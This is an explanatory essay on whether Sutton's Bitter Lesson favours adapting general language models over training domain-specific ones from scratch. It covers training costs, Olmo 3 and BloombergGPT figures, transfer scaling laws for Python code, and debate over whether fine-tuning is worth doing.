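# The Bitter Lesson and Domain-Specific Models: Fine-Tuning a General Model or Training from Scratch

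## Ways to make a specialised model, and what the bitter lesson says

A hospital with years of clinical notes, or a bank with filings, research reports and client correspondence, may want a language model that does well on its own kind of work. It can adapt a general model, which a developer has already trained on text from many fields, or train its own from scratch. Most organisations adapt. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Maini and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to download a strong general model and train it further on the private data.

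People who defend that recipe often cite Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, argued that general methods that take advantage of growing computation end up beating methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. People disagree about whether his argument extends to the choice between general and niche models.

### How pretraining works

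A language model's parameters, or weights, are adjustable numbers that together determine its output for a given input. A small model has about a hundred million of them and a very large one has a trillion. Text enters the model as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023), in *BloombergGPT*, counted an average of 4.9 characters per token in the text that Bloomberg, the financial data company, assembled for its own model.

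Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of real text up to some point and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then checks which token did come next, and charges a penalty:

penalty = −log p(actual next token, given all the tokens before it)

If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the penalty is 0.69. If it gave one in a hundred, the penalty is 4.6. The average penalty over a body of text is the loss, so lower is better. After each batch of text the program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and then it takes the next batch. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies its own answers, and that is how developers can pretrain on trillions of tokens. (Some older models, including several in medicine, fill in hidden words instead of predicting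 the next one. The principle is the same.)

The computation this takes grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Double both and the bill quadruples.

Few developers publish how that bill divides between the stages. The Allen Institute for AI did so for the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a model whose data and code are public. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give the number of GPUs, the chips that do the work, and the days each stage took. Multiplying these out gives approximate GPU-hours:

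| Stage of Olmo 3 32B | Data | GPU-hours | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | 977,000 | 100% |
| Midtraining (two parallel runs on selected data, with evaluations) | 100 billion tokens per run | 37,000 | 4% |
| One supervised fine-tuning run | curated example answers | 9,200 | 1% |

The whole effort took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That figure excludes most of the research behind the recipe, which the team had worked out on smaller models. By comparison, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading general system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

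The later stages look just as small when measured in data. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining and 45 billion for all later stages, which is under 1%. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining used to account for 90 to 99% of all training computation, but developers now also put significant amounts into later stages.

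### Five routes to a specialised model

*Training from scratch* is pretraining that starts from random weights. The model starts with no grammar or medical knowledge, and everything it can do at the end comes from the data its owner supplied. The owner therefore needs a great deal of data and has to pay for all of the pretraining. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments choosing between the two, gives a figure of about 6.4 million GPU-hours for Llama 3 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model. Hardware also fails at this scale. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during the 54-day pretraining of its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.

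In return, the owner controls everything, including the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer built on general text may split a drug or enzyme name into meaningless fragments, while one built on domain text can keep it whole. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026), which compares training from scratch with continued pretraining, uses new tokenizers built on the software corpus for its from-scratch models. According to *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (2025), continued pretraining normally keeps the base model's vocabulary. The same survey describes training from scratch as impractical for most work in those disciplines because of the data and computation it requires.

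The phrase "from scratch" describes the starting weights. It is easy to hear it as "on domain data only", and for many of the best-known examples that is wrong. Take three models that all started from random weights:

- Clinical-T5-Base, one of the models in *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), trained on 40 billion tokens of clinical text and no general text at all.
- BloombergGPT drew on a corpus of 363 billion financial tokens and 345 billion general ones, so about 49% of the corpus had no special connection to finance.
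- Lang1 comes from Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*. They mixed 80 billion tokens from the records of the hospital system NYU Langone Health with 627 billion tokens from the internet. Only 11% of that mixture is clinical.

When a from-scratch model beats an adapted one, the general text in its training data may be part of the reason. Training from scratch can also take relatively little computation. Clinical-T5-Base has 220 million parameters, and by the parameters-times-tokens rule, its pretraining took roughly one twenty-thousandth of the computation that went into Olmo 3 32B.

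*Continued pretraining* trains an existing general model further on raw domain text, updating its weights with the same objective as before. For example, Chen et al. (2025), in *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge*, minimise the ordinary next-token loss on their new corpus. They also give the method's other common name, domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT). Terminology in this area is inconsistent. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) classes continued pretraining as "post-training" because the model has already been pretrained.

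Continuing to train an existing model takes less data than training from scratch, because the model already has general abilities. For example, the developers of Clinical-T5-Base made a
related model of the same size by training an existing one on 13 billion clinical tokens. That model had already been trained on 34 billion tokens of general text and half a billion tokens of biomedical text. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites code, medical and legal models made this way, and states the assumption that a model starting from existing weights keeps part of what it had learned while it takes in new material. This assumption can fail, because general ability can drop as the model trains on narrow data, which researchers call forgetting.

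The clearest comparison of training compute in Lu and colleagues' figures involves SEA-LION, a Singapore government-funded family of models for Southeast Asian languages. The SEA-LION team continued pretraining a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 200 billion tokens, then tuned it on about 17 million pairs of instructions and answers. This took about 76,000 GPU-hours, or 1.2% of the 6.4 million needed to train Llama 3 70B from scratch. The counts mix two types of GPU, so the ratio is rough. Still, Meta had already done nearly all of the computation behind the finished model when it trained Llama.

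*Fine-tuning* comes later and is smaller in scale. The data is usually examples of the task itself, such as a question with a good answer or a clinical note with the right billing code. The owner can update all the weights, or use a cheaper method like LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Sometimes very little data is enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, although those examples were a stronger model's outputs rather than existing records.

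One fine-tuning run to turn Olmo 3 32B into a general reasoner used about 1% as much computation as pretraining. A hospital with a few thousand labelled notes would need far less computation, but it might spend more on people, since experts have to write or check the examples. Fine-tuning also takes trial and error. Ettinger and colleagues ran four learning rates side by side to find a good one. The method has two known hazards. A model can overfit, meaning it memorises a small dataset and does worse on new cases, and it can forget what it learned before fine-tuning.

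The distinction between fine-tuning and continued pretraining is loose. Baek and colleagues, for instance, use "fine-tuning" for a final stage of training on the domain dataset alone, even when that dataset has hundreds of millions of tokens. Authors tend to choose between the terms based on how much data there is and when in training it is used.

*Specialised pretraining* brings the domain data forward. Instead of saving it for the end, the developer mixes it into general pretraining from the start, as a small share of the tokens, and afterwards fine-tunes on the same data. Because the domain dataset is small and pretraining is long, the model meets each document many times. If T is the total number of pretraining tokens, δ the share that comes from the domain and D the size of the domain dataset, the number of passes is

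E = δT / D

With 300 million domain tokens, a run of 200 billion tokens and a share of 5%, that makes about 33 passes.

Specialised pretraining is technically also training from scratch, since the weights start out random. It differs in that domain data makes up only a small share of the pretraining data and is used again in fine-tuning. Lang1, which was pretrained on a mix containing 11% clinical text and then fine-tuned, is a borderline case. Specialised pretraining needs much less domain data than a purely clinical or financial model would, but it requires a full pretraining run, so it can't be applied to a finished, downloaded model. Baek and colleagues argue that an owner can recover the cost if a smaller model then does the work of a larger one, because smaller models cost less to run.

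*Prompting* does not change the model's weights. The user writes instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model continues from that text. Wu and colleagues call the version with examples few-shot prompting and say it makes it easier for people to automate a new task. A common extension is retrieval, where software finds relevant documents in a private database and adds them to the prompt. SkillsFuture Singapore, a government agency, uses such a system on 30,000 customer cases a quarter.

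This approach has no training cost, only a charge for each token the model processes, and Lu and colleagues rate it as the fastest route to a working system. One drawback is that, with an ordinary commercial service, data leaves the organisation's own network. Providers also replace or retire model versions within months to about a year, whether or not the customer is ready. And because the charge recurs with every request, a hospital that processes millions of notes pays far more than one that processes a few hundred.

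An organisation can combine these routes, and most do. Wu and colleagues trained BloombergGPT from scratch and then tested it with few-shot prompts. Jiang and colleagues pretrained Lang1 and then fine-tuned it for each hospital task. An organisation that pretrains its own model usually still has to fine-tune or prompt it, so the main decision is whether to start from somebody else's weights.

### Sutton's essay

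Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson* on 13 March 2019. Its main claim is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

Sutton explains this by generalising Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to an exponential fall in the cost of a unit of computation. If that cost halved every two years, for example, a fixed budget would buy 32 times as much computation after a decade. But researchers mostly work as though the computation available to them will stay the same, in which case building in what people know about the problem is one of the few ways to improve a system. That assumption holds for only about as long as a typical research project.

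Sutton names search and learning as two kinds of method that can keep making use of more computation. A search program works through possible actions and their consequences, and more computation lets it look further ahead. A learning program adjusts itself using data or its own experience, and more computation lets it process more of either. Sutton then gives four historical examples.

The methods that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had been working on programs that captured human understanding of the game. According to Sutton, they were poor losers who objected that "brute force" was not a general strategy and that people did not play that way.

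Go followed the same course about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge and special features of the game, but all of it proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search at scale. Learning also mattered, as programs played against themselves to learn a value function, an estimate of how good a position is.

The speech recognition example begins with a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical technique that needed much more computation, and the statistical methods won. Over the following decades, statistics and computation came to dominate the whole field of language processing. Sutton treats deep learning as the latest step in the same direction.

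In computer vision, early researchers designed methods to look for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-crafted local features. Deep neural networks replaced these methods, and Sutton says that the networks use only convolution (applying the same small filter all over an image) and certain kinds of invariance. Both are facts about images that people chose to build in, so the lesson is evidently compatible with a little human knowledge, though Sutton does not say how much.

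From these cases he draws a pattern with four steps:

1. Researchers try to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This helps in the short term, always, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. Over the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back.
4. A breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

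The lesson is bitter for the people who lose in the fourth step, because the winning method defeats an approach they preferred, one centred on human insight. Sutton's evidence is a set of historical examples. He gives no figures and examines no case where built-in knowledge kept its lead, so the "always" in the second step rests on his experience of the field.

Sutton writes that using human knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", but he thinks that in practice they tend to. Researchers who spend time on one have less for the other, and they become attached to the approach they have invested in. Methods that rely heavily on human knowledge also grow complicated, which makes it harder for them to benefit from more computation.

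The essay closes with a second lesson, that the contents of minds, including our ideas of space, objects and symmetry, are hopelessly complex. Sutton therefore argues that designers should stop looking for simple versions of these ideas to program in, and should supply only the "meta-methods" that can find such complexity. He wants agents that can discover as people do, not ones "which contain what we have discovered".

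## Does the lesson about general methods extend to general models?

Written out in full, the argument that leads from Sutton's essay to the advice "adapt a general model" has four premises:

1. Methods that exploit more computation win in the long run.
2. A general model receives far more computation and data than any one niche model.
3. What the general model learns transfers to the niche.
4. Niche users can get hold of the general model and adapt it.

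Therefore adapting a general model beats training a niche one from scratch.

Sutton's essay supports only the first premise, because he compares ways of building AI systems and doesn't discuss pretrained models. The other three are factual claims about particular models and fields, so they could hold for insurance letters and fail for protein sequences. Even if all four are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A general model may learn a lot that is useful to a hospital, while a model trained only on hospital records learns more of what that hospital needs. Sutton gives no amounts that would show which effect is larger.

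### General methods can produce specialist models

A hospital that trains a standard network from random weights on raw clinical notes is using a general method. It can use the same network design and next-token loss as the developer of a general model, and nobody writes down any rules about medicine. Sutton contrasts learning with hand-built knowledge, and both the hospital and the developer rely on learning.

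Game-playing programs show the difference between a general method and a general model. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, and its successor MuZero added 57 Atari video games. Michael Nielsen points out in his notes on Sutton's essay that neither system had hand-engineered features. But each game needed its own training. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel relayed the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that MuZero was a general framework for training specialised players. Sutton answered that its makers had not tried to build one agent for all the games, and that the idea was "totally general". He may well be right, but some of the best examples of the lesson are niche models trained from scratch.

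### Sutton's own view of language models

Patel also asked about people who use the essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. They can use massive computation, up to the limits of the text on the internet, but they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, since people wrote that text. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If that happens, language models would be another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed.

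Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience afterwards. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but in practice always has been. He speculated that this is because people get locked into the approach they began with. An organisation that adapts a general model follows a plan similar to Patel's, since it assumes that somebody else's pretraining is a good place to start.

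Sutton thinks language models are probably the wrong starting point, so citing him does little to support adapting one. It does little to support training from scratch either, at least where the data is text, because a network that predicts clinical notes is imitating people just as much as one that predicts web pages.

Sutton now puts little weight on the essay as a forecast. He told Patel that it was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not apply to the next 70 years. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from experience.

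### Is choosing domain data a way of building in knowledge?

Someone could object that a medical corpus is human knowledge. An expert decides which documents belong in it and may design a tokenizer around drug names. The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a broader version of this objection in *A Better Lesson*, his 2019 reply to Sutton. He argued that celebrated learning systems still depend on human ingenuity, for example in designing image networks and preparing their training data.

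But if selecting data breaks the rule, developers of general models break it too. The Olmo 3 team, for example, selected its midtraining data. Choosing a corpus mostly determines what the model should be good at, much as choosing Go determined what AlphaZero would play. The network still has to learn what a good move is, or which symptoms go together. A domain tokenizer comes closer to breaking the rule, because it fixes in advance which strings count as units.

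A narrow corpus also runs out. Sutton judges a method by whether it keeps improving as computation grows. A network training on 40 billion clinical tokens can use more computation only by getting larger or by training on the same notes again, and at some point neither helps much. A self-play program doesn't face this limit, since it can use more computation to generate new games. General language models do face it, but they have trillions of tokens to train on first.

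### Critics of the lesson itself

Nielsen questions the historical evidence in notes he describes as rapidly written and by a non-expert. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, examined about 200 million positions a second, but it also evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many of them from expert chess knowledge. One feature gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by a pawn that could capture, and Deep Blue's makers considered this feature critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen calls the machine a hybrid. He guesses, without claiming evidence, that Deep Blue would have easily beaten anything built on AlphaZero's approach in 1997.

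His other complaint is that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. For a bank or hospital that will replace its model after two years, a method that becomes better only after ten years is the wrong choice.

The physicist Kyle Cranmer, who later took up the debate in *The Bittersweet Lesson*, objects, drawing on experience in science. Nielsen quotes him on lattice field theory, which computes the behaviour of subatomic particles on a grid. Cranmer says ordinary deep learning is close to hopeless there but works once researchers build in the symmetries of the physics. Without them, a network seems to need far more data and computation, perhaps exponentially more. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed and suggested that the lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

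Rezende's version is the most useful for someone choosing a model. Nobody can write down the symmetries of a discharge summary or an earnings call, so there is little exact knowledge to build into a text model. Sutton's first premise is therefore fairly likely to hold for text, but less likely to hold for physical data.

### How fast general models improve, and why

General models receive far more computation than niche ones, as the gap between Olmo 3 and Clinical-T5-Base showed. But how quickly the general alternative improves during a niche project matters more to an owner.

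Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured that pace by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting this formula to 1,324 scores gave capabilities of 1.60 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 2.65 for GPT-5. The capability of the best available models rose by about 0.55 a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

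They then separated the effect of computation from everything else. Within a family of Llama models that share a training recipe and differ in computation F, capability rises with the logarithm of F:

C = k log F + b

The slope k averaged 0.168. The term b represents the quality of the recipe, and it rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. So the computation needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. With computation held fixed, capability would still have grown by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the total growth. These rough estimates rest on three Llama families, and the plausible range for the factor of 6 is 1 to 50. The recipe also includes the training data, so part of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data.

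Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has since published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), 机器之心's detailed Chinese report on the article. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The largest may be exceptions, as a commenter noted under a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

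Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models shows how much can change after pretraining. The capability score is Anthropic's in-house version of an index that uses Ho and colleagues' method. OpenAI measured the losses on its own code.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four by this measure, and o3 still beat it by 12 points. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training program rewards successful attempts.

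These figures count against the idea that the biggest training run wins, but less against Sutton's claim, which is about general methods. A better optimiser or a better way of rewarding correct answers is a general method and contains no medical or financial knowledge. The developers also used computation to find many of these improvements. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all require it.

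A niche developer can use published improvements too, but the factor of 6 probably doesn't apply at every scale. If it did, a from-scratch model that cost $6 million to train last year would cost $1 million now. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in small training runs, or even hurt, and help much only in large ones. In his invented example, a design called mixture of experts improves efficiency 1.1 times in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times in one of 10^25. Clinical-T5-Base used about 5 × 10^19 operations, by the common rule of six operations per parameter per token. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also supports this, because in its small-scale experiments the improvements that work equally well at any scale had little combined effect. A hospital training a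 small model would therefore miss much of the progress available to general developers.

The claim about data is weaker than the one about computation. A general model is trained on more text in total, but that text may include almost none of the kind its user cares about. Hospital records, for example, are mostly private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds its own speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. An outside developer couldn't get those recordings by spending more on computation.

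### Whether the learning transfers

A general model helps in a niche only if training on other text improves its work there. Sutton doubts that deep learning produces this kind of transfer. "We're not seeing transfer anywhere," he told Patel. He argued that the usual training procedure finds a solution to the problems in the training data, but nothing in the procedure favours solutions that generalise well. When a network does generalise, he thinks it is because researchers fiddled with it until it did. Patel countered that language models had gone from failing at basic arithmetic to solving olympiad problems. Sutton replied that nobody knows what was already in those models' training data.

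A developer can measure the benefit of pretraining without knowing its mechanism by training one model from random weights and another from pretrained weights, then comparing them on the target data. Researchers have run this comparison on programming code and found large gains from pretraining in some conditions and losses in others.

The benchmark data of Ho and colleagues are a smaller reason for caution. Their single capability number predicts most scores well, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. They also think their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so a gain of 0.55 units a year on that scale could mean much less improvement on billing codes.

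Sutton's "big world hypothesis" is also an argument for continued learning on the job. He told Patel that people become useful at work by encountering their own particular part of the world, including its clients and their preferences, and that the world is too large for anyone to supply all of that knowledge beforehand. This gives a hospital a reason to train a model on its own notes, but no particular reason to start from random weights.

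### Whether niche users can get the best models

An organisation can prompt a closed model, and some vendors offer limited fine-tuning. But it generally needs an open-weight model to continue pretraining on private data, so the gap between open and closed models limits how good its starting point can be.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the gap between open and closed models in days. For each open model, he found when a publicly available closed model had first matched its score on a combined benchmark index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

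Mozilla fitted a trend to a different measure, the length of task that models can complete, and estimated a lag of about 4.4 months. At the pace Ho and colleagues found, a lag of three or four months amounts to 0.14 to 0.18 units, between a quarter and a third of the increase from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which is a small disadvantage in most niches.

The true gap may be wider. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Anthropic's figures support this, since its best unreleased model scored 186.3 on the company's index in November, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Benchmarks can also overstate how capable open models are. By Raschka's method, DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind when it came out, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think newer open models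 such as Kimi K3 are capable of such work. They also warn against judging all models by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its era.

Adapting a model can be hard even with the weights. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla reviewed came with the full recipe for its training data. Without that recipe, a hospital can't easily check whether its test questions were in the model's training data, or mix some of the original data back in to limit forgetting. Olmo 3 is a useful exception because its data is public.

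### The advice not to fine-tune at all

Some people who build products on AI models go further than the original inference and say an organisation shouldn't even fine-tune, because the next general model will outperform the fine-tuned one. This view is associated with Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. *bitter lesson*, a wiki page that summarises his position, gives the rule as "Don't fine-tune when you can use the frontier model." *All insights*, a collection of podcast notes, quotes him telling founders, "We build for the model six months from now." When Cherny began work on Claude Code in September 2024, the model behind it could barely program. By its general release, the tool still wrote only about a tenth of his code, but the approach succeeded when later models improved.

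Miessler (2026), in *Why I Believe in SOTA Models Over Custom Ones*, defends a similar position for a different reason. He argues that tasks that look narrow, such as labelling emails, usually require much more than one area of expertise. If so, a specialised model will fail on the parts of the job its owner overlooked. Chris Lu, a co-founder of the writing-software company Copy.ai, said in an interview for Sacra's *Workflows Over Fine-Tuning at Copy.ai* that models were improving too quickly for fine-tuning to be worth the time. However, Sacra reports that the company does fine-tune for narrow jobs with exact labels and clear criteria for success.

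The argument from speed is about depreciation, and a little arithmetic shows when it works. Suppose specialising a model raises its score on the owner's task by g points, and new general models gain r points a year on that task without any help from the owner. A specialised model that nobody updates then keeps its lead for

g / r years.

A 10-point lead lasts six months if general models improve by 20 points a year, in which case Cherny's advice is sound. It lasts five years if they improve on the task by only 2 points a year, perhaps because their developers never see similar data.

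The owner can also fine-tune again from the newer model. Kyle Corbitt, the head of the fine-tuning company OpenPipe, argues in Sacra's *Prompt-first, fine-tune at scale* that better base models barely change the trade-off between fine-tuning and prompting. Sacra explains that a stronger base also raises what fine-tuning can achieve. Corbitt has a product to sell, but the argument holds as long as training on the same examples still improves the new model. The old weights lose their value, but the owner can reuse the labelled examples, and another fine-tuning run is cheap compared with pretraining. An owner who trained from scratch has to pay to repeat the whole pretraining run to catch up, so rapid progress in general models is a much stronger argument against training from scratch than against fine-tuning.

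## Programming code: how much data general pretraining replaces

In 2021 researchers at OpenAI measured the benefit of general pretraining for programming code as the amount of extra data a data owner would otherwise have to collect. Code suits this measurement because so much of it is public that an experimenter can train one model on a few pages and another on billions of characters, and see where pretraining stops helping.

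Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained three groups of models to predict Python code. The first group started from random weights and trained only on Python. The second trained first on 24 billion characters of English (web pages, Wikipedia and books), and the third on an equal mix of English and code in other languages, such as C and Java. Both groups then trained on Python. The team varied both the model size and the amount of Python by a factor of about 10,000, and trained each model until its loss on unseen Python stopped falling. They call the Python stage fine-tuning, though others would call it continued pretraining.

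### Converting a lower loss into data

With little Python to train on, a pretrained model reaches a lower loss than one trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues converted this difference in loss into an amount of data, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to collect more files. They measured the loss of a pretrained model fine-tuned on D_F characters of Python, then worked out how much Python a from-scratch model of the same size needs to reach that loss. That amount minus D_F is the *effective data transferred*, D_T. In one example, they fine-tuned a model with 40 million parameters on 300,000 characters of Python, and D_T was about 1,000 times as large as D_F.

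When Python is scarce, a simple formula fits the results well:

D_T = k (D_F)^α (N)^β

N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only encode vocabulary and word position. The other three values are constants that the team fitted to its experiments:

| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half English text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

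Take a model with a billion parameters and an owner with a million characters of Python, perhaps 30,000 lines. N^0.38 comes to about 2,630 and (D_F)^0.18 to about 12, so D_T is 19,000 × 12 × 2,630, or roughly 600 million characters. Pretraining on English has replaced 600 times as much Python as the owner has. Here is the same calculation for other amounts:

| Owner's Python (characters) | Worth of English pretraining | Multiple of owner's data | Worth of English-and-code pretraining | Multiple of owner's data |
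|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 600 million | 600 | 2.1 billion | 2,100 |
| 10 million | 910 million | 91 | 2.6 billion | 260 |
| 100 million | 1.4 billion | 14 | 3.2 billion | 32 |

These are rough figures. For the 40-million-parameter example, the formula gives a multiple of about 470, less than half the figure the team gives.

The multiple shrinks because the transfer grows much more slowly than the owner's data. Going from a million characters to 100 million raises D_T by a factor of only 2.3. Dividing the formula by D_F gives

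D_T / D_F = k N^β / (D_F)^(1−α)

and with α at 0.18, each tenfold increase in Python cuts this multiple by a factor of 6.6. A likely reason is that English and Python overlap only in part. Python files contain English comments and function names, and a model pretrained on English already knows how to handle those. A from-scratch model can learn the same things from Python if it gets enough of it, and after that the head start is worth little.

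The exponents also help in deciding whether to enlarge the model or collect more data. For English pretraining, β is about twice α, so making the model ten times larger adds about as much effective data as collecting a hundred times more Python. Hernandez and colleagues interpret α as a measure of how far the pretraining data is from the target.

When Python data was scarce, models trained from scratch stopped improving as they got larger, so extra computation did not help them. Pretrained models kept improving with size on the same small dataset, though more slowly than they would have with plentiful data. So an owner with little data needs general pretraining to benefit from growing computation, which bears directly on Sutton's argument.

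The results also give some support to specialist models. Replacing half of the English pretraining text with code in other languages increased transfer about tenfold for a model not yet trained on Python, an increase the team called modest. They concluded that training on Python is much better than training on related languages, and that people should train entirely on data from their own domain if they can.

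### When the formula stops working

The formula applies only in what Hernandez and colleagues call the *low-data regime*. They estimated D(N), the amount of Python a model of a given size needs to come within 1% of the loss it would reach with unlimited Python. A dataset is in the low-data regime if it is less than a tenth of D(N). Larger models need more data to get that close, so a dataset that is too large for the low-data regime with a small model can fall within it with a larger one.

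Beyond that limit the fit breaks down. Models with about a million parameters and more than 100 million characters of Python did better when trained from scratch than after pretraining. The pretrained models still did worse when given ten or even a hundred times D(N). The formula can't describe this, since it never gives a negative value for D_T. Hernandez and colleagues call the effect *ossification*. They suggest that pretraining can leave the weights in a bad starting position, from which the model has trouble recovering.

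On this evidence, the problem probably shouldn't worry someone choosing a model today very much. A million parameters is tiny, and the team says that large models may behave differently. They also took their training settings from earlier work on training English models from scratch, and they didn't investigate whether better settings would have fixed the problem.

The study has other limits. On the smallest datasets, training ended before the learning rate had finished its initial rise, which may have distorted those results. The team tested only Python and one type of network, and they measured how well models predict code, not whether the code they write works. They did check whether scraps of Python in the English text could explain the benefit. With no Python training, their larger models did about as well as if Python had made up 0.3% of the English dataset, so the team added that much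 Python. If hidden Python had explained the original result, this should have doubled the effective data, but the effective data grew by a factor of 4.5. They concluded that most of the benefit came from English.

### Measuring the gap that pretraining can't close

The 2021 formula has no term for the amount of pretraining. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, filled part of that hole with a different formula, which he took from earlier work on images:

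loss = (A p^−α + G) f^−β + E

Here p is the number of pretraining steps and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. (The constants α and β are unrelated to the earlier α and β.) E is the loss that no amount of training removes, because the data is partly unpredictable. As p grows, A p^−α shrinks towards zero, but G, which Barnett calls the *transfer gap*, stays the same. Only data from the target field reduces that part of the loss, however long the general pretraining lasts.

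He took 15 snapshots of one 2.8-billion-parameter model at different points in its pretraining, then fine-tuned them on small samples from five datasets:

| Dataset | Transfer gap G | Irreducible loss E |
|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies from a fictional universe | 2.57 | 0.54 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 1.37 |
| Enron company emails | 0.60 | 1.37 |
| House cat genome | 0.55 | 2.68 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 1.76 |

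The gap is small for the mathematics papers because, although they were new, the model had seen plenty of similar text. It is large for the invented biographies, which contain facts found nowhere else. For the biographies, the fitted formula gives a pretraining term of about 0.05 at the last snapshot's 143,000 steps, compared with a gap of 2.57. More general pretraining would therefore have barely helped, while more biographies would have. A firm whose value lies in private facts about its own clients is in the same situation.

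A low G can mean either that transfer works well or that there is hardly anything to learn, as the cat genome result shows. DNA is very unlike English, and Barnett had expected a large gap. He attributes the small one to the high irreducible loss. The model found little learnable structure in the genome, which left little room for a gap.

Barnett used one model size and fine-tuning samples of at most 1,100 tokens, and he warns against applying the numbers elsewhere. He also didn't train any models from scratch, so his results help an owner choose between a longer-pretrained base and more domain data, which is a slightly different choice from whether to fine-tune or train from scratch.

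### Codex and Code Llama reach different answers

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, a large code model that OpenAI built in the same year as the transfer law. The team collected 159 gigabytes of Python from 54 million public software repositories. They expected GPT-3, OpenAI's general model of the time, to be a better starting point than random weights, because programmers would give Codex instructions in English. To their surprise, they "did not observe improvements when starting from a pre-trained language model". The pretrained versions reached their final level faster, though, so the team used them anyway.

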